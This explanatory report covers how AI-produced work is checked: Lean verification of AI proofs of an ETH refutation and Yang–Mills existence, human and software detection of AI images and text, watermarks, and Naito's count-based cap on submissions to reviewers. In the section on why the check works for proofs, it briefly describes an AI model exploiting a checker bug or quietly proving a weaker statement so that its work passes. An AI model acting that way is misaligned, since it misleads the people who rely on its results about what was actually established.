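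Checking such a statement takes care because the statement has to define what counts as an algorithm and a step. If one step could do unlimited work, the theorem would be trivial. Formalising these details is also tedious. Fortnow's *Complexity and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026) describes a fact about running time that he had left out of an earlier written proof because it was so obvious, but that is very complicated to prove in Lean.

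Anthropic published its own refutation, also with a Lean proof. The record for Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) labels the text as primarily AI-generated and says humans understand "some parts". Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's paper as saying that AI models compared the Lean proof with the printed one. The headline could mislead, because Lean checked the formal proof and only the match between the two versions depends on the models' judgment.

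Within two days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs with weaker bounds, and Fortnow recommends starting with O'Donnell's. A month later, Cook (2026) reported a still simpler refutation in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Impagliazzo and Paturi agreed to study OpenAI's proof with Ryan Williams. Fortnow was willing to treat the hypothesis as false before verifying anything himself, so the simpler proofs were probably more useful for understanding the result than for establishing it.

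People also have to work out what the theorem is useful for. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The refutation matters mainly for theory, where many papers had proved that some other problem is hard if the hypothesis is true. Those proofs are still valid, and a kernel would still accept them, but since the hypothesis is false, they no longer give a reason to think the other problems are hard.

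### The Yang–Mills committee

OpenAI announced the Yang–Mills proof on the same day. Quantum Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists have used it for decades. OpenAI proved that the "pure" form of the theory, without matter, exists as a well-defined mathematical object in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). This is half of a Millennium Prize problem, which also asks for a proof that the theory has a "mass gap".

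OpenAI gave its material to five outside experts: Michael Douglas, David Gross, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and whether the formal version agreed with the informal one. Lausson (2026), in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, puts the informal proof at 1,147 pages. At an assumed hour per page, one person would need more than six months of full-time work to read it.

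By 25 November, Douglas and colleagues had assessed OpenAI's first submission. They relied on the computer to check that the formal proof was valid, and considered the hard question to be "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". At first, the formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

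The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction builds on. Lean does not check credit, since a step is equally valid whoever thought of it. Judging credit takes someone who knows the literature well enough to recognise an old idea in new notation.

Some researchers objected to the committee's decision to withhold the proof during its review. The committee replied that a short delay allows a proof to be released with an account of what it does and doesn't establish. But it also thought the physics community should set the policy. On 25 November it released the remaining material and marked each item as unassessed.

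### Why the check works for proofs

Checking a proof in Lean resembles the slow searches, not feature search, because the kernel has to process every step and its work grows with the proof's length. But a computer can do this quickly, and it doesn't become careless when errors are rare.

The check is also reliable because a formal proof is valid if every step follows the rules, and the kernel checks exactly that. Such a direct check is unusual. The length of a book report, for example, is only indirect evidence that the pupil read the book. Programmers can sometimes come close to this kind of check, for instance by proving that the shares of a bill always add up to the total. But nobody has a formal definition of a safe reply to a patient or of a source that supports a claim, so a kernel can't check for either.

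Making a bad proof look convincing does not help it pass Lean's checks, but an AI model could exploit a bug or prove an easier statement than the one intended. Bastounis and colleagues warn that a model could easily change the meaning of a text to get code that compiles. People can prevent much of this by agreeing on the formal statement before anyone looks for a proof. Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures collection could supply these statements, but some are very long. A proposed entry for the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard mathematical library, and someone would have to check that this code defines the right things.

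## Telling AI-made text and images from human work

Sometimes a reviewer needs to know who or what made something. A teacher may want to know whether a pupil wrote an essay, and a dating site user may want to know whether a profile picture shows a real person. Surface features can be direct evidence here, because a sixth finger or a phrase that chatbots overuse comes from the process that made the work. Images are the closest match to laboratory search tasks, since a flaw in a picture might stand out like a red spot among green ones.

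### Flaws that people see in a second

Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, ran a public website where people judged whether pictures were photographs or AI images. In the main phase, 37,568 people judged 149 real photographs and 450 images from Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion. The researchers had picked the 450 as the most realistic of more than 3,000. From the sixth image on, the site randomly varied how long each image stayed on screen.

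| Viewing time | Accuracy on AI images | Share of AI images that people identified no better than by guessing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 second | 72% | 43% |
| 5 seconds | 77% | 30% |
| 10 seconds | 80% | 25% |
| 20 seconds | 82% | 17% |

Accuracy on real photographs also rose from 72% to 77% in the first five seconds, but then levelled off. A visible flaw, such as a hand with six fingers, can come close to proving that an image is AI-made, but nothing visible proves that a photograph is real. A person looking at a real photograph can only keep searching for flaws and finding none.

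Kamali and colleagues sorted the flaws into five kinds, which call for different knowledge:

| Kind of flaw | Example | What the viewer has to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anatomical | A neck that is far too long | How bodies look |
| Stylistic | Waxy skin | How photographs look |
| Functional | A guitar with slack strings | How the object works |
| Physical | Shadows pointing in different directions | How light behaves |
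| Social or cultural | Ukrainian soldiers in the wrong uniform | What people there wear and do |

The researchers then labelled the flaws in 218 of the harder AI images. After one second, people recognised 60% of the images with stylistic flaws, 59% of those with anatomical flaws and 55% of those with functional flaws. With unlimited time, accuracy improved by 18% for functional flaws and by 11% for each of the other two. Only 20 images had physical flaws and 12 had social or cultural ones, too few for a useful comparison.

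Spotting a bad hand takes knowledge of anatomy, but people know hands so well that they use that knowledge almost instantly. They correctly judged a picture of three students with malformed fingers 84% of the time, but a picture of a tennis player with a lopsided racket and slack strings only 54% of the time. People also seem to look mainly at bodies. Anatomy came up in 61% of their comments and functional flaws in only 21%, although functional flaws were slightly more common in the labelled images.

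That habit may explain which scenes are hardest. Kamali's participants did worse on AI portraits (73%) than on AI pictures of a whole person (77%), which show more of the body. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues collected about 287,000 judgments from an online game for *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* People were right 62% of the time, doing best on portraits and badly on landscapes, which may contain no body.

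### Have the flaws faded?

Kamali's images date from 2024, and studies of newer images have found different accuracy rates. Das, in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, found that US adults recognised AI images from early Midjourney models about 71% of the time, but those from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, tested 1,664 people on real portraits and portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3, both available in July 2025, and found an average accuracy of 85%.

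Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, compared five face generators directly, with 524 people. Each person judged faces from one generator before and after a short training. Some received general training that covered all five generators, and others received training on the generator they were tested on. These are the average scores when people saw one face at a time:

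| Generator | General training: before → after | Specific training: before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| StyleGAN2 (2020) | 57% → 68% | 58% → 68% |
| StyleGAN3 (2021) | 65% → 72% | 65% → 79% |
| GRAM-HD (2023) | 73% → 77% | 70% → 83% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | 88% → 81% | 89% → 97% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 75% → 76% | 82% → 94% |

Before training, people found the faces from the two newest generators easiest to spot. Their overall look may have given them away. When the researchers inspected 100 faces from each generator, more than half of GPT-5's looked too perfect, although none had the malformed teeth, mismatched earrings or warped glasses that turned up in faces from older generators.

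Detection rates also depend on how researchers choose the images. Guo and colleagues used pictures straight from the generators. Gilbert (2026) reports in *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* that psychologists in Australia first removed faces with obvious flaws, and that their participants then did only slightly better than chance. Of the 125 participants, 36 were "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional memory for faces, and even they did only a little better. In Kamali's experiment, the hand-picked images were harder to identify than 84% of fresh images from the same prompts. Fraudsters can also pick their most convincing images, so tests on unselected images probably overstate how well people would catch deliberate fakes.

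### What training adds

General training made people worse at spotting Stable Diffusion faces, perhaps because they had learned to look for flaws that those faces rarely have. Training specific to one generator worked much better, but it requires knowing which generator made the picture, and people looking at a stranger's profile seldom know that. Five months later, 342 of the participants took another test and were not significantly less accurate. Because the faces came from the same generator as before, this result shows that people remember the cues, but not whether the cues will work on future images.

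Training can also make people too suspicious. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, cite earlier courses that helped people catch AI faces but also led them to mistake more real faces for AI. Their 30-minute course for 32 US intelligence analysts avoided this. Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%, mostly because the analysts recognized more real photographs as real. The experiment took place in 2024 and used images from that time.

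In a newer course, Amy Dawel, one of the psychologists behind the super-recogniser study, and her colleagues taught people to judge six qualities of the whole face instead of looking for glitches. AI faces tend to be more symmetrical, better proportioned and more attractive than real ones, and less expressive, distinctive and memorable. *Six features can help you spot AI-generated faces* (Macdonald, 2026) reports that the training almost doubled people's ability to spot AI faces. *Scientists Think This Is the Best Way to Detect AI Slop Imagery* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that some participants were almost perfectly accurate. These qualities may remain useful for longer than glitches such as malformed ears, because generators learn what is typical from millions of faces. But some real people have symmetrical, attractive faces, and a viewer who relies on these cues will sometimes call them fake.

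### Ordinary readers and frequent users

AI-written text has no visible flaw like the extra fingers in some AI images, and in early experiments readers could hardly tell it from human writing. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, asked 4,600 people to judge whether a person or an AI had written self-descriptions of the kind found on dating, job and holiday-rental sites. In the three main experiments, people were right 50% to 52% of the time. Neither payment for correct answers nor immediate feedback helped.

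The readers weren't guessing at random. They agreed with each other more than chance would allow, because they shared the same mistaken ideas:

| Feature | What readers took it for | What it indicated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical errors | AI | A human |
| Long words | AI | A human |
| Talk of family | A human | Neither |
| Repetition | AI | AI |

If readers had relied only on repetition and nonsense, they would have been right about 59% of the time. Jakesch and colleagues also used the readers' mistaken ideas to select AI texts that would seem human. People judged 66% of those texts to be human-written, compared with 52% of the texts that humans wrote.

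Those language models predate ChatGPT, and some readers have since had a lot of practice. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired freelancers to read articles of under 1,000 words, half from publications such as *National Geographic* and half by AI models given the same headlines. On the first 60 articles, four people who rarely or never used chatbots for writing caught 57% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones. Five people who often used them caught 93% and wrongly flagged about 4%. The majority vote of these five was wrong on one of 300 articles.

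Individually, the five readers were less reliable. One took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and caught only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, the newest model in the test, and none of those written with instructions to sound human. The vote still worked because the five relied on different cues. Russell and colleagues recruited four of them because their backgrounds resembled that of an early high scorer, so the experiment can't show how common the skill is among heavy users. The models are also about two years old, and newer ones may write differently.

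The five explained every decision, and these were their most common reasons:

| Cue | Share of explanations | Typical sign of AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vocabulary | 53% | Words such as "crucial" and "testament" |
| Sentence structure | 36% | Examples always in threes |
| Grammar and punctuation | 25% | No small mistakes |
| Originality | 24% | No humour or surprises |
| Quotations | 22% | Every expert talks in the same way |
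| Clarity | 20% | Too much explanation |

A program could count the words, the lists of three and the mistakes, but judging originality, clarity and how the quotations sound requires reading the whole article. A word list alone would also produce false alarms. When the five wrongly flagged a human article, it was often because its author had used a word like "delve".

The freelancers earned $2 per article, or $15 to $30 an hour, so reading an article and writing an explanation took them four to eight minutes. A five-person vote takes 20 to 40 minutes of work in total. That may be worthwhile before accusing a student of cheating, but no website could do it for every post.

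### Detectors and watermarks

Detection programs judge text from statistical patterns, such as how predictable each word is, so they are surface checks and take almost no human time. On Russell's 300 articles, the commercial detector Pangram caught 98% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 2% of the human ones. GPTZero caught 85% and wrongly flagged under 1%. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports a newer test in which both programs classified all 200 human texts and all 200 AI texts correctly. Even with no errors in 200 human texts, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 1.5% (3/200, a standard approximation for the upper limit).

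The false-alarm rate also depends on which verdicts count as calling a text AI-made. Both programs can label a text "mixed" as well as "AI" or "human". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very few false alarms for the "AI" label, but about ten times as many for GPTZero when "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts also count.

As with invented references, even a low rate of false alarms matters when what you're looking for is rare. If AI wrote only 10 of 1,000 essays, a detector that caught 95% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the human ones would accuse about as many innocent students as guilty ones.

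Detectors work much less well on rewritten text. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) cites a test in which two detectors, at a 1% false alarm rate, caught 91% to 94% of text that came straight from a model but only 15% to 31% of human text that a model had rewritten. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that after machine rewriting, Pangram's average scores fell close to zero and it agreed only weakly with GPTZero. Pangram did much better in Russell's experiment, where it caught 90% of the articles that a model had written to sound human.

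Some of these misses are hard to call mistakes. If a chatbot polishes a paragraph that a person wrote, the claims are the person's but much of the wording is the chatbot's, so neither "human" nor "AI" describes it well. High scores can also mislead. *Humanized but Still True?* mentions several collections of scientific texts in which line breaks alone are enough to tell the human texts from the AI ones, so a detector could score well on them without learning anything about writing.

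General AI models can now beat people at spotting AI-made pictures. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, tested 19 models on the portraits from the earlier experiment with people. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93%, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties and 66% for people in their sixties. Claude Fable 5 recognised every AI portrait but called 23% of the real photographs AI. People mistook AI portraits for real photographs about as often as they mistook real photographs for AI.

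A watermark is a hidden mark that the developer builds into a model's output. In one common design for text, a secret key splits the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the model is made slightly more likely to pick from one of them, the favored half. A person who doesn't know the key would pick from the favored half about 50% of the time. A 200-word text by that person would have about 100 favored words, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7. A count of 140 or more is over five standard deviations above that average and would occur by chance in fewer than one in ten million such texts.

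This makes false alarms extremely rare, and the developer can calculate their rate in advance. But rewriting replaces many of the words and moves the count back towards 100. Russell and colleagues point out that the company providing the model also has to cooperate for watermarking to work. A missing watermark therefore doesn't show that a person wrote the text. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues note that cropping and compression can also make image watermarks unreliable.

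### Origin and accuracy

A text's accuracy doesn't prove who wrote it, since a person can write that a blue whale is a fish and a chatbot can write that it is a mammal. The five readers in Russell's study identified the source of almost every article without checking its facts. The researchers did not measure factual accuracy because the readers seldom seemed to use it as a cue.

In comparisons of human and AI work, neither is consistently better. In METR's study, maintainers accepted human code changes more often than AI ones, but the doctors in the g-AMIE trial rated the AI's cases above those of less experienced doctors. Both results depend on the task, the model and the people it was compared with.

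Suppose an editor receives 100 articles by people and 100 by AI, and 8 of the human articles and 12 of the AI ones contain serious errors. With a perfect detector, the editor could reject every AI article, which would remove 12 of the 20 faulty articles along with 88 sound ones. The 8 faulty human articles would still go to print. Knowing an article's origin may be more useful for deciding what to check first, such as the references in an AI article.

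Origin is better evidence of accuracy for images than for text, because a photograph records something that was in front of a camera. In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, someone posted an AI image of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail stopped trains until it had completed safety inspections, and 32 services ran late, according to Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues. A detector might have identified the image as AI-made, but it couldn't have shown that the bridge was safe. A real photograph of a different damaged bridge, wrongly captioned, could also have stopped the trains, and an accurate AI detector would not have flagged it.

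## Limiting submissions by countable features

A patent application with fifty claims (numbered statements of what the patent would protect), 120 pages and eighty references will probably take much longer to examine than one with three claims and ten pages. These counts help a patent office estimate its workload, though they don't show whether the invention is new. Naito's *Flow-by-Flow* proposes using such counts to limit how much material reaches reviewers, without judging its quality.

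The proposal is one author's theoretical work, and nobody has tried the full design. Naito calls its central inequality an "uncalibrated hypothesis" and had to assume the parameter ranges in the simulation. The proposal is meant for fields where errors do serious harm, no mechanical check can settle whether a submission is right, a person or organisation is responsible for mistakes, and anyone can submit. Patent examination, court filings and peer review fit. A hospital whose own doctors use AI doesn't, because the number of patients limits how much the doctors produce.

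### Volume, load and capacity

In an earlier paper, *The Supervision Paradox* (2026), Naito argued that human oversight becomes a formality once AI output exceeds what people can check, and proposed daily caps on cases. That argument considered only the number of outputs. *Flow-by-Flow* adds the work each one takes:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of submissions in a period, L is the reviewer time each one takes, and C is the total reviewer time available. If 100 reviewers each have 30 hours a week and a paper takes six hours, they can review 500 papers a week. If 600 arrive, the reviewers must leave 100 unread or cut the time for each paper to five hours.

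Giving reviewers less time seems to make their reviews worse. Naito cites research by Frakes and Wasserman on patent examiners, who had fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average.

Naito divides the per-item load into three parts and predicts how each will change as AI becomes more accurate:

| Part | What the reviewer does | Predicted change |
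| --- | --- | --- |
| Triage | Decides whether a passage is a fact, an inference, an opinion, a story or a calculation | Does not fall |
| Judgment | Checks the passage by the standard that suits it | Falls, but largely because reviewers check less |
| Response | Acts on the result, for example by writing a reasoned rejection | Does not fall, and total work grows with the number of accepted outputs |

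Naito explains triage by comparing AI output with a thermometer. People reading a thermometer already know the number is a temperature, so they only have to compare it with the normal range. But a reader who finds "sales should recover by spring" in an AI-written report has to work out whether this is a calculation, an inference or an opinion before deciding how to check it.

The prediction about judgment relies on the prevalence effect, while the prediction about response follows from counting. If 99 of 100 AI outputs are correct instead of 30, people have 69 more to act on, but much of that extra work may be worth doing. A drug regulator that approves more good drugs has more to monitor, but patients also have more treatments.

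### How much time triage takes

The evidence that triage takes a lot of mental effort is weak. In the April 2026 version, Naito supports the claim with theories of consciousness, research on decision fatigue, and Schneider and Shiffrin's 1977 work on automatic processing. That work did involve visual search, but Naito cites it only for the general point that practised tasks become automatic while new and ambiguous ones require conscious effort. Naito cites no comparison of feature search with categorical search. In the revised version, Naito cites one visual search study, on rare targets, to support the claim about judgment.

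Search experiments would be weak support anyway. People take longer to find a bird in a list of nouns than to find the word "raven", but neither task involves deciding whether a sentence states a fact or an opinion.

The April version also treats triage as telling AI text from human text, and argues that triage must take longer as the two become harder to tell apart. But identifying AI text is a different task from triage, and a harder task doesn't always take longer, because people who can't tell the difference may just guess. The revised version separates the two tasks. Naito still expects uncertainty about who wrote a text to slow triage, but acknowledges that nobody has measured by how much.

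Triage may be unusually easy in the fields the proposal is meant for, because the format of the documents helps readers find what they need. Patent applications list their claims separately from the description, and legal briefs often separate the facts from the argument.

Naito says no established method measures the three parts separately, but a simple experiment could estimate how long triage takes. Two groups would review the same 40 passages, with one group also seeing a correct label on each passage, such as "inference" or "calculation". If both groups caught the same share of errors, but the group with labels took 60 minutes and the other took 70, triage would take about 15 seconds per passage. Repeating the experiment with text from older and newer models would test whether triage time stays the same as AI improves.

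### How soon reviewers run out of time

Suppose an office can do 150 hours of review a week and receives 100 hours of work. Its capacity is s = 1.5 times its load. If the load grows by a fraction g each year while capacity stays fixed, the load reaches capacity after t years, when

(1 + g)^t = s

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

t = ln(s) / ln(1 + g)

With g = 0.30, the office has 0.405 / 0.262 ≈ 1.5 years. The load grows by about 30% a year if the number of submissions grows by 18% and the time to review each one grows by 10% (1.18 × 1.10 ≈ 1.30).

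Doubling the staff raises s to 3 and gives the office 2.6 more years. A second doubling would add another 2.6 years but require twice as many new reviewers as the first.

| Change | Years until overload |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1.5 |
| Halve growth to 15% | 2.9 |
| Double capacity | 4.2 |
| Do both | 7.9 |
| Stop growth | Never |

Naito concludes that slowing growth makes a more lasting difference than adding reviewers. That is true over a long enough period, but in this case doubling capacity gives the office more time than halving growth. If growth is 30%, halving it is the better choice only when capacity is already more than about 2.2 times the load. An office already near capacity may need more reviewers first.

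Hiring the same number of reviewers every year only postpones the problem, because a workload that grows by a steady percentage eventually outgrows what they can review. To keep up, review capacity must grow by the same percentage as the workload.

AI could add capacity much faster than hiring, but Naito objects that someone must then check the AI's verdicts, which brings the work back to people. This objection is only partly convincing, because people can check a sample of the verdicts, and the sample doesn't have to grow with the number of submissions. But sampling isn't enough if the law requires a named person to examine every application, and it won't show whether the AI is right about a particular patent.

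### The score and the cap

To estimate the load from a submission, Naito divides each count by the median for past submissions in the same field, raises any result below 1 to 1, and multiplies the results. With three features and equal weights, the score is

S = max(1, x₁) × max(1, x₂) × max(1, x₃)

A patent application with twice the usual number of claims, pages and references scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Each factor has a minimum of 1, which prevents applicants from offsetting one very large count with two small ones. An application with ten times the usual number of claims but a fifth of the usual pages and references therefore scores 10 × 1 × 1 = 10 instead of 10 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4. Each institution would adjust the weights using its own records of review times.

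The office also caps review time, for example at 100 hours a week, and carries unfinished work over to the next week. Submissions with ordinary scores go straight into the queue if the submitter has proved their identity and stayed within a personal allowance. Other submissions incur an extra cost that rises with the score.

As an example of such a burden, Naito suggests making submitters wait in an office that checks their identity at the start and end. If the base time were two hours, someone whose submission scored eight times the threshold would wait sixteen hours. Naito doesn't recommend adopting this as it stands, because it would be especially hard on disabled people, people in remote areas and applicants in poor countries.

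The aim is to make people spend time, which AI can't copy. Companies could still pay employees to wait. If a submission is worth $10,000, waiting costs $30 an hour and the score is twice the threshold, the base time would have to exceed 166 hours to deter the company. Waiting would therefore deter people who submit thousands of nearly worthless applications, but not those with one valuable application.

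The score is useful only if the counts predict how long a review will take. Naito cites Harhoff and Wagner's study of more than 200,000 European patent applications, in which those with more claims took longer to examine. But nobody has tested the combined score against actual review times.

Counts can also be a very poor guide to how hard an individual submission is to review. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, point out that a short AI answer may contain an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a longer one on familiar material may be easy to check. The cap would still protect reviewers, because it counts the hours they actually spend. But the extra burden would fall on the author of the long, easy paper instead of the author of the short, difficult one.

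### How much time the design buys

In 100,000 simulated cases, Naito compared the full design with hiring more reviewers alone. Naito drew each parameter at random from an assumed range and assumed that the limit on submissions would hold volume to twice its starting level. Reviewers ran out of time after a median of five years with hiring alone and eight years with the full design. The "gain" below is the median number of extra years under the full design.

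| Assumptions | Full design lasts longer | Tie | Hiring alone lasts longer | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main ranges | 91.2% | 7.0% | 1.8% | 3 years |
| Score halves the load at first, but the effect fades over five years | 19.9% | 48.7% | 31.4% | 0 |
| Score has no effect | 16.1% | 29.1% | 54.9% | −1 year |
| Per-item load does not grow | 94.5% | 5.5% | 0% | At least 16 years |

The results depend heavily on how long the score works. If submitters learn to evade it within about six years, the full design beats hiring alone in fewer than half of the cases, however well the score worked at first. Naito thinks submitters may need only a year or two. Running a useless score would leave an office worse off than hiring alone, because the simulation assumes that the score takes money away from hiring.

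A limit on submissions is a safer choice. In the simulation, a limit that takes nothing away from hiring never does worse than hiring alone. A limit is also enough on its own if the number of submissions is growing but the work per submission isn't.

The results also depend on the choice of model. In the April version, Naito reported that the full design avoided overload for more than 30 years in most cases. The revised version lists the same parameter ranges, but almost none of its cases avoid overload for that long. By year 20, more than 90% of demand is beyond capacity under every strategy, so even the full design would leave most submissions waiting.

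### What happened under real limits

Patent offices already charge for some countable features. The European Patent Office charges for each claim after the fifteenth and each page after the thirty-fifth. According to a study by Lefebre and colleagues, cited by Naito, applicants filed fewer claims after the office introduced its extra claim fees in 2008 but kept the same breadth of protection. The fees changed how people wrote applications, but the drop in claims doesn't show how much examination time the office saved.

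Patent applicants in the United States pay for extra claims but very little for extra length, and their descriptions have been getting longer for more than two decades. Patent lawyers advise clients on how to avoid claim fees by combining several claims into one. In 2007, the US patent office tried a stricter rule that automatically allowed applicants only five independent claims and 25 claims in total. It withdrew the rule in 2009 after a court challenge.

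Naito combines several counts to make this kind of evasion harder, since an applicant who uses fewer claims may need more words for each one. But chatbots are good at rewriting text to meet several limits at once. An applicant can ask for fifteen pages, ten claims and the same legal protection, then ask again until the draft fits. Naito accepts that submitters may eventually learn to satisfy every count, leaving differences that only a careful reader can judge.

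Limits on the number of submissions are harder to evade by rewriting. In October 2026, arXiv announced a limit of two submissions a month for each submitter. Mathematics submissions from January to August were 33.5% higher than in the same months of 2025, according to research that Naito cites. It is too early to know how much the limit will help. It should stop one person from uploading dozens of papers, but most researchers write fewer than 24 a year, so total submissions could still rise if more people submit.

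A limit on submissions per author can also let the total grow a lot. Suppose a conference that usually receives 1,000 papers allows five per author. If every paper had one author, 400 people could submit 2,000 papers, twice the usual number, within the limit. Naito's simulation assumes that volume stops growing once it has doubled, but a per-author limit can't ensure that if the number of authors keeps growing.

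Language models can increase output even if nobody is trying to flood a journal. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, analysed more than two million preprints and found that authors who adopted language models increased their output by 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on their field and background. These increases happen once, so they can't be used directly as yearly growth in the formula. Naito assumes that adoption spreads over several years and uses growth of 10% to 27% a year.

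Kusumegi and colleagues also found that more complex writing was associated with better manuscripts among papers written without a language model, but with weaker manuscripts among papers written with one. An editor who used complexity to decide which papers deserved a careful review would therefore tend to choose the weaker AI-assisted ones. Length could also become a misleading guide to review time, because a chatbot can add ten pages of routine background or squeeze a difficult argument into two pages.

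### When a better filter doesn't help

An institution could also try to reduce the load by filtering out bad submissions before anyone reviews them. *Content Filtering with Inattentive Information Consumers* (Ball, Bono and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to study how people respond to such a filter. Its examples include spam and misinformation. The filter blocks some messages and forwards the rest, and the reader decides how carefully to examine what arrives. Careful examination takes time and effort, so readers skip it when a message is very likely to be good or very likely to be bad.

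If senders don't react to the filter, improving it never hurts the reader, but small improvements may not help. Suppose a reader ignores all messages when more than 30% are malicious. A filter that lowers the malicious share from 60% to 50% doesn't help, because the reader still ignores everything. A filter may also block so many good messages that the reader would be better off without it. In both cases, accuracy has to pass a threshold before the reader benefits.

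These results assume that whoever runs the filter cares about the reader's time. Ball and colleagues show that someone who doesn't may forward too much and leave the reader to sort it out. A journal that relies on unpaid reviewers could have the same incentive. In the model, an accurate enough filter solves this problem because it makes blocking suspicious messages worthwhile even for someone who ignores the reader's time.

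The results are worse when attackers choose how many malicious messages to send. Suppose readers accept everything without checking as long as no more than 5% of the messages they receive are malicious. With a filter that forwards everything, they receive 95 good messages and 5 malicious ones. A better filter blocks 90% of the malicious messages, but also 10% of the good ones. The attacker responds by sending 45 malicious messages. On average, 4.5 of these reach readers, along with 85.5 good messages. The malicious share is still 5%, so readers still don't check.

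The reader has lost 9.5 good messages and avoided only half a malicious one. If a malicious message does ten times as much harm as losing a good one, the reader is worse off than before. Ball and colleagues prove that improving a filter can leave readers worse off, and that readers in their model never examine messages when attackers respond this way. The model assumes that attackers can send more messages with little or no effort or expense, which is realistic for spam but less so for papers that require months of laboratory work.

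A limit based on counts reduces the number of submissions without trying to remove the bad ones. If 10% of submissions have serious faults and the limit halves the number without favouring good or bad ones, 10% of the remaining submissions will still have serious faults, but reviewers will have twice as long for each one. They would lose the benefit of that extra time if they treated admission to the queue as a sign of quality and checked less carefully.
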